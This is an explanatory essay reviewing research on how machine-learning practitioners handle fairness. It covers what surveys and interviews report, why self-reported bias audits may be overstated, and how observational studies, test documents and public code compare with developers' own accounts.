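More than 120 studies found that practitioners lack knowledge or training, including those who work on responsible AI. Interview studies from 2021, 2022 and 2025 all found practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits but didn't understand how the toolkits' measures differ. Some applied every measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the sex column, although other data can reveal a person's sex.

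More than 100 studies report that the available tools and guidelines are too general. Practitioners in healthcare want tools that take account of clinical guidelines, those in finance have to deal with fair-lending rules, and chatbot developers say most fairness software was designed for systems that sort people into categories. Holstein and colleagues had found a similar problem, as some of their interviewees had searched the research literature for fairness measures and found none that suited their products.

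Fairness testing has changed more. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never done any. Those who did test had often stumbled on a problem or started checking after a casual conversation with a colleague. A 2019 study described companies that told staff to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, instead of actively looking for bias.

Practitioners in studies published after 2023 follow more deliberate routines. Smith and colleagues (2025) interviewed fairness specialists whose companies had built dedicated pipelines that test each model with a fixed sequence of checks. In other recent studies, teams looked for likely bias while still deciding what the system should predict. Practitioners also use open-source fairness toolkits more than they did before 2022, when many had never heard of them.

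Interview studies show that fairness testing has become routine in some companies, but not in how many. As companies create jobs with titles such as "AI ethics specialist", researchers can easily find those people and invite them to interviews. Companies with these jobs are also more likely to test routinely, so the studies could describe more routine testing each year even if most teams had changed nothing. The survey by Voria and colleagues helps correct for this because it accepted people with any machine-learning experience. Its respondents said that teams used several testing methods less often than they balanced their data.

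### When every sample leans the same way

The strength of a finding that recurs in 120 studies depends on how different the studies are from one another. Their errors tend to cancel out when they run in different directions, but not when all the studies recruit the same sort of person and so repeat the same mistake.

The studies in the review have a lot in common. Most included Americans, and researchers usually found participants through contacts or open calls. Holstein and colleagues asked interviewees about their challenges and needs, and many later researchers did the same. People asked about their difficulties for an hour will describe some, and "not enough time" and "not enough support" are complaints one would hear in most jobs. The review counted how many papers mention a problem. It didn't count how many participants said they had all the support they needed, and few papers would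 have reported that.

The reviewers have all written studies of the kind they were reviewing, and three of them, Holstein, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan, co-wrote the 2019 study. They built the first part of their collection from 45 papers they already knew. This background gave them a good understanding of the field, but it may also have made familiar themes easier to spot than unfamiliar ones.

The volunteers in these studies probably care more about fairness than other practitioners do. If even they often can't tell one fairness measure from another, their less interested colleagues are unlikely to do better. This shared skew therefore probably makes the lack of knowledge look smaller than it is, so the finding is more likely to hold among other practitioners.

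The same reasoning weakens the evidence of progress, because volunteers who care about fairness are more likely to work where someone tests for it, or to have started the testing themselves.

The complaint about lack of support is harder to judge. A sample skewed toward people who care about fairness may exaggerate it, because someone who wants to spend a month on fairness will feel unsupported on a team where an indifferent colleague sees no problem. But the people who have asked for time and been refused are also the best sources on those refusals. Hearing from the managers who refused them would help.

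Agreement between groups with different reasons for their answers should count for more than another dozen interviews with engineers. The executives Bughin surveyed reported that organisations struggle to apply the responsible-AI guidelines that big technology companies publish, because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of development. Practitioners in interviews from 2024 and 2025 described the same problem with their own companies' policies. The two groups differ in seniority, in what they stand to lose, and in how they were studied. Their agreement would be more convincing if the executives had been criticising their own guidelines, since they risk nothing by criticising someone else's.

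## Whether what developers say matches what they do

Developers who describe their team's bias testing in a survey or focus group have several reasons to make it sound better than it is. To learn how accurate these descriptions are, researchers need to compare them with other evidence, such as screen recordings or the code the team wrote.

Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, surveyed 61 people who work on AI, most of them in development, between October and December 2024. Most respondents thought that diversity and inclusion were essential for reducing bias, with 87% saying that diverse data help and 67% saying the same of diverse teams. But only 41% reported that their organisation audits its datasets for bias, and 18% said that it had fully implemented policies on diversity and inclusion in AI. All of these figures come from the respondents' own answers, so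 comparing them isn't enough to establish whether developers do what they say.

Malik and colleagues call this a gap between perception and practice, but both figures are self-reports. The 87% reflects what individuals believe, while the 41% reflects what they say about their employers. The researchers also describe the 41% inconsistently, once as the share whose organisations conduct audits and once as the share who believe that audits help.

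### Why the 41% could be wrong

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer look good. Suppose that 20% of teams audit their data, and that a quarter of the people on the other teams say that theirs do too. The survey would then find:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%

Loyalty to an employer also leads developers to make the company sound more careful than it is. Fear of exposure can have the same effect, though some fearful developers answer "not sure" or skip the question instead. A resentful developer, such as one whose manager cancelled an audit, may make the company sound more negligent than it is.

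Some respondents don't know or don't remember what their organisation does about bias. In Malik and colleagues' survey, 30% were unsure how their organisation evaluates whether its AI systems are inclusive, and most of these were early in their careers. A developer may report a single audit done after bad press as routine, or may not know about audits that another department runs.

Respondents can also interpret "audit" differently, as they do "fairness". One might take it to mean comparing error rates between groups, while another might think of a lawyer reading a document. Malik and colleagues gave definitions and examples, but they accept that people may still have understood the terms differently.

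Surveys are more prone to misunderstanding and bad memory, because nobody is there to clarify what "audit" means or point out that the last one was two years ago. In a focus group, the moderator and other participants can correct such mistakes, but people lose the privacy of a survey because they answer in front of others, and colleagues may pressure one another.

### Four ways to get better answers

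The simplest remedy is to ask about a specific past episode, as Krueger and Casey advise focus-group moderators to do. A survey could ask, "Who compared the results for men and women before your last release, and what did they find?" A specific episode is easier to remember, and a question about it is harder to answer with a vague boast. The question should be about the most recent release, because people who choose their own example will probably pick the one they are proudest of. Holstein and colleagues asked about specific episodes in their interviews, but Voria and colleagues' survey asked only for a general rating of frequency.

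Fairness surveys most commonly encourage candour by keeping answers anonymous, as Malik and colleagues did, but people can still decline to answer. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous survey in which every question was optional. Of the 71 people who started, 56 finished at least one section and 21 finished the whole survey. The questions about the workplace came last, and the researchers suspect that their sensitivity put some people off. Eleven respondents said that their organisation would provide enough time and resources to deal with a fairness concern, and ten said that it wouldn't. If the people who left early mostly worked for unsupportive companies, the survey understates how many practitioners lack support. Some practitioners refused to take Oldfield's survey because of their employers,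 although it was also anonymous.

Researchers can also ask indirectly. They can ask about other people, for example, "How often do teams in your field release a model without checking it for bias?" Respondents can then describe their own habits without admitting to them, though the answers will include some hearsay. Researchers can also ask about something broader and see whether fairness comes up, as fairness researchers have done more than once. Veale and colleagues, for example, asked public servants whether anything surprising had happened.

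A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researcher. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, get four harmless statements, such as "I changed jobs in the last two years" and "My team missed a deadline this year". The other half get the same four plus a fifth: "My team has released a model without checking it for bias." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true. If the first half average 2.0 and the second half 2.4, the fifth statement accounts for the difference, so about 40% of respondents are on teams that have released an unchecked model.

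This method is less precise than a direct question. Suppose that 267 people drawn at random take part, and that each harmless statement is true for half of them, independently of the others. The margin of error on the 40% would be about 25 percentage points, against six for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 5,000 people, so unsurprisingly the fairness surveys by Holstein, Ferrara, Voria, Jakesch, Oldfield and Malik didn't use this method. Better-chosen statements would reduce that number, but probably not to the few hundred people these researchers recruited.

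None of these methods helps when a developer sincerely but wrongly believes that the team handles bias well, so someone has to examine the team's work to detect the mistake.

### Watching people build a model

Besides running their survey, Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners use fairness toolkits, which are free collections of code for measuring and reducing bias. All 11 had faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit. The researchers first asked them to build a model that predicts which pupils need tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools, while considering possible unfairness. The practitioners then spent about half an hour exploring two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and tried to apply one, thinking aloud as they worked.

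Nine of the 11 treated sex as a sensitive feature. Seven tried to make the model fair only by removing or ignoring such features, and none of them considered whether other features might reveal the same information. All seven could still have honestly said in a survey that they take steps to reduce bias.

Several participants said they would consult experts on education or law before choosing an approach. When they wrote code, however, most copied it from the toolkits' tutorials, and only one tried to think through what the choice of fairness measure would imply. Five of the seven people who had planned to predict a numerical score switched to sorting pupils into categories, because the toolkits supported that better. Participants weren't necessarily insincere, since the session had no experts to consult, but their stated intentions revealed little about what they would do with half an hour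 and a tutorial.

In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) didn't tell participants that they were interested in fairness until the end of the study. They paid 51 data scientists $80 each to spend about two hours building a model that would approve or reject loans without human review. The researchers had invented the data, in which 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants had received loans. They also built a tool that warns data scientists about problems such as missing data or the use of race as a predictor. They randomly assigned 17 people each to get warnings throughout, only near the end, or never, and then examined everyone's code.

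| Warnings | Used race or gender in the final model | Called such use a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Only near the end | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Throughout | 5 of 17 | 10 of 17 |

Twelve and seven add up to 19, more than the 17 people in the group without warnings, so at least two of them used race or gender and also called it a problem. The same holds for the group warned near the end. One participant in that group said that the model "makes decisions using race & sex so that can't be exactly fair", but submitted it anyway. Even in the group warned throughout, one person knowingly kept these features because they made the model more accurate.

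Harrison and colleagues caution against treating the counts as proportions for the whole profession, and they ran no statistical tests between the groups. But if the warnings had no effect, randomly splitting the 34 people in the first and last groups would produce a difference this large in this direction only about one time in 50.

Deng's participants mostly dropped sex from their models, while most of Harrison's participants who had not been warned about fairness kept race or gender. The samples and tasks differed, but raising the subject of fairness probably changed what people did. Asking about fairness in a survey or focus group may likewise lead people to describe how they would work with fairness in mind.

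### What a story and a toolkit changed

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, tested whether a reminder or a tool changes behaviour. They recruited 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience and didn't tell them that the study concerned responsible practice. Each person did two one-hour tasks on separate days while sharing their screen. In one they predicted the risk of bank loans, and in the other, people's incomes for a housing-benefit scheme.

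Nobody got help in the first session. In the second, six people read a short story about discrimination, such as one about banks giving women worse offers than similar men. The other six used Aequitas, a toolkit that checks a model's results for bias. The researchers watched for 12 practices, including examining groups within the data and auditing the model for bias. They also compared how often the model's positive predictions were wrong for disadvantaged people and for others, using a ratio where 1 means equally often.

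| Measure | Story group, first and second session | Toolkit group, first and second session |
|---|---|---|
| Practices, out of 12 | 2.8 → 5.7 | 3.7 → 8.2 |
| People who audited the model for bias | 0 of 6 → 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 → 6 of 6 |
| Ratio of wrong positive predictions | 2.05 → 1.65 | 2.45 → 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 59% → 60% | 61% → 58% |

According to the abstract, both the story and the toolkit made the models fairer, but only the toolkit's effect was statistically significant. With six people in each group, the study was also too small to detect a moderate loss of accuracy.

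The rise in good practices is less impressive than it looks. People in the story group performed 17 more practices in the second session than in the first, but only six of those were specifically about fairness: four audits, one examination of groups in the data and one use of a fairness-aware training method. The others included trying more models and adjusting their settings, which data scientists also do to improve accuracy. The session without help always came first, so experience from that session may explain part of the rise, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. More audits were also to be expected, since the researchers gave people a tool for auditing bias.

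The first sessions, when nobody had mentioned bias, are more useful for judging self-reports. None of the 12 experienced data scientists audited their model for bias. Two examined sensitive groups in the data, which was the closest any of them came to the dataset audits that 41% of Malik and colleagues' respondents reported. If 41% of data scientists did this by habit, a random group of 12 would include two or fewer of them about one time in 14. This suggests that respondents overstate how often they do audits, but it is not conclusive, and a company may have other people who do them.

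Participants also rated how the story or toolkit had affected their motivation, on a scale from -2 to 2. The average was 2 in both groups, so all 12 must have chosen the highest rating. Yet the toolkit group followed more of the good practices than the story group and ended up with fairer models. A researcher who had only the ratings would have concluded that the story and the toolkit worked equally well. The ratings were probably generous because participants gave them to the researchers who had designed the study.

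### Test plans and public code

People behave differently at work, so researchers have also looked for evidence of what teams do there. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. The participants worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, a language model for education, and facial recognition. They also supplied test plans and internal documents, which the researchers used to check the interview answers.

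Checking interviews against documents is the right idea, but the paper doesn't report how many documents the researchers received, which projects they came from, or whether any contradicted an interview. Participants also chose what to hand over, and a team without a test plan had nothing to provide. The researchers withhold the company's name but cite news coverage of one project that names the company, so the interviewees had less protection than they may have expected.

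The interviews show how a team could report fairness testing without doing any. Most of the testing was improvised, and some participants offered overall accuracy, precision or recall as a check for bias. Suppose a facial recognition model correctly identifies 855 of 900 people with lighter skin and 45 of 100 people with darker skin. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it fails to identify more than half of the people with darker skin. A tester who calculated only overall accuracy could sincerely tick "we test for bias". Another participant warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

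Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied public code on GitHub instead of interviewing developers. In March 2025 they searched for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries and found 1,885 candidates. They removed the many that only mentioned a library, loaded it without using it, or used something unrelated with the same name, which left 204 projects. In 144 of these (71%), people were learning about the libraries or trying them out, for instance by writing a tutorial. The other 60 dealt with real-world problems such as credit approval or keeping patients in treatment.

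In the survey by Ferrara and colleagues, at least 60% of respondents had used each of five fairness tools, but that could include people who had only followed a tutorial once. Even code that calls a fairness library may have nothing to do with fairness. One project that Das and colleagues describe used a library only to convert its data into a different format.

The 71% isn't a fair estimate of how companies use these libraries, though, because companies keep most of their code private, while tutorials are meant to be public. The researchers also searched only for Python code and removed real-world projects with a single contributor, which raised the share of learning projects. The number of real-world projects has grown steadily, but Das and colleagues point out that the number of machine-learning projects in general has grown too.

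### What to ask people and what to watch

Self-reports are most useful for learning about developers' needs, reasons and obstacles. Harrison and colleagues analyzed participants' code and found that 12 of the 17 people who got no warnings used race or gender, but they couldn't tell why from the code. Participants gave reasons in their written answers. One wanted accuracy, and another ignored the warnings because they "only popped up at the end". People can misjudge their own reasons, but there is no better source for them.

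The obstacles developers describe to researchers also appear in evidence that wasn't produced for research. Das and colleagues analysed 4,212 posts from the pages where people discuss problems with fairness libraries. Developers there struggled to work out what fairness means in a particular context and often asked which method to use, as practitioners have told interviewers for years. People posting there wanted working code, so they had little reason to exaggerate or hide their confusion.

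Developers' unflattering answers about their own work deserve more trust than flattering ones. In Deng and colleagues' anonymous survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and most of the people the researchers observed did so. One of Dong and colleagues' participants said of their normal work, "I only care about accuracy and F-1" (another performance measure), and the study's first sessions support this.

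Self-reports are much worse at measuring how often and how thoroughly people test for bias. Respondents have to remember and count their tests and judge the quality of their own work, and pressure to look good affects their answers. Researchers do better when they ask for facts they could check, such as the date of the last comparison between groups and what changed as a result.

Observing participants also has limits. A participant working alone on invented data has no colleague to object, no lawyer to approve the release and no customer who might complain. Any of these people could make a real team more careful than the participants were, while a deadline or an impatient manager could make it less careful. Dong and colleagues also disabled AI assistants, so their study provides little evidence about data scientists who mainly review code written by an AI system.

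Public code doesn't record steps developers take outside the code, such as a decision not to build a product or the captioning team's change of wording for doctors and nurses. It can show that someone calculated a fairness measure, but seldom whether anyone acted on the result.

None of these researchers has published a comparison of what a person said and what that person did at work. De Souza Santos and colleagues came closest. In a follow-up, researchers could ask a team how it tested its last three releases, then choose one and request its test records. Companies would need a good reason to agree, and those that did would probably keep better records than most.
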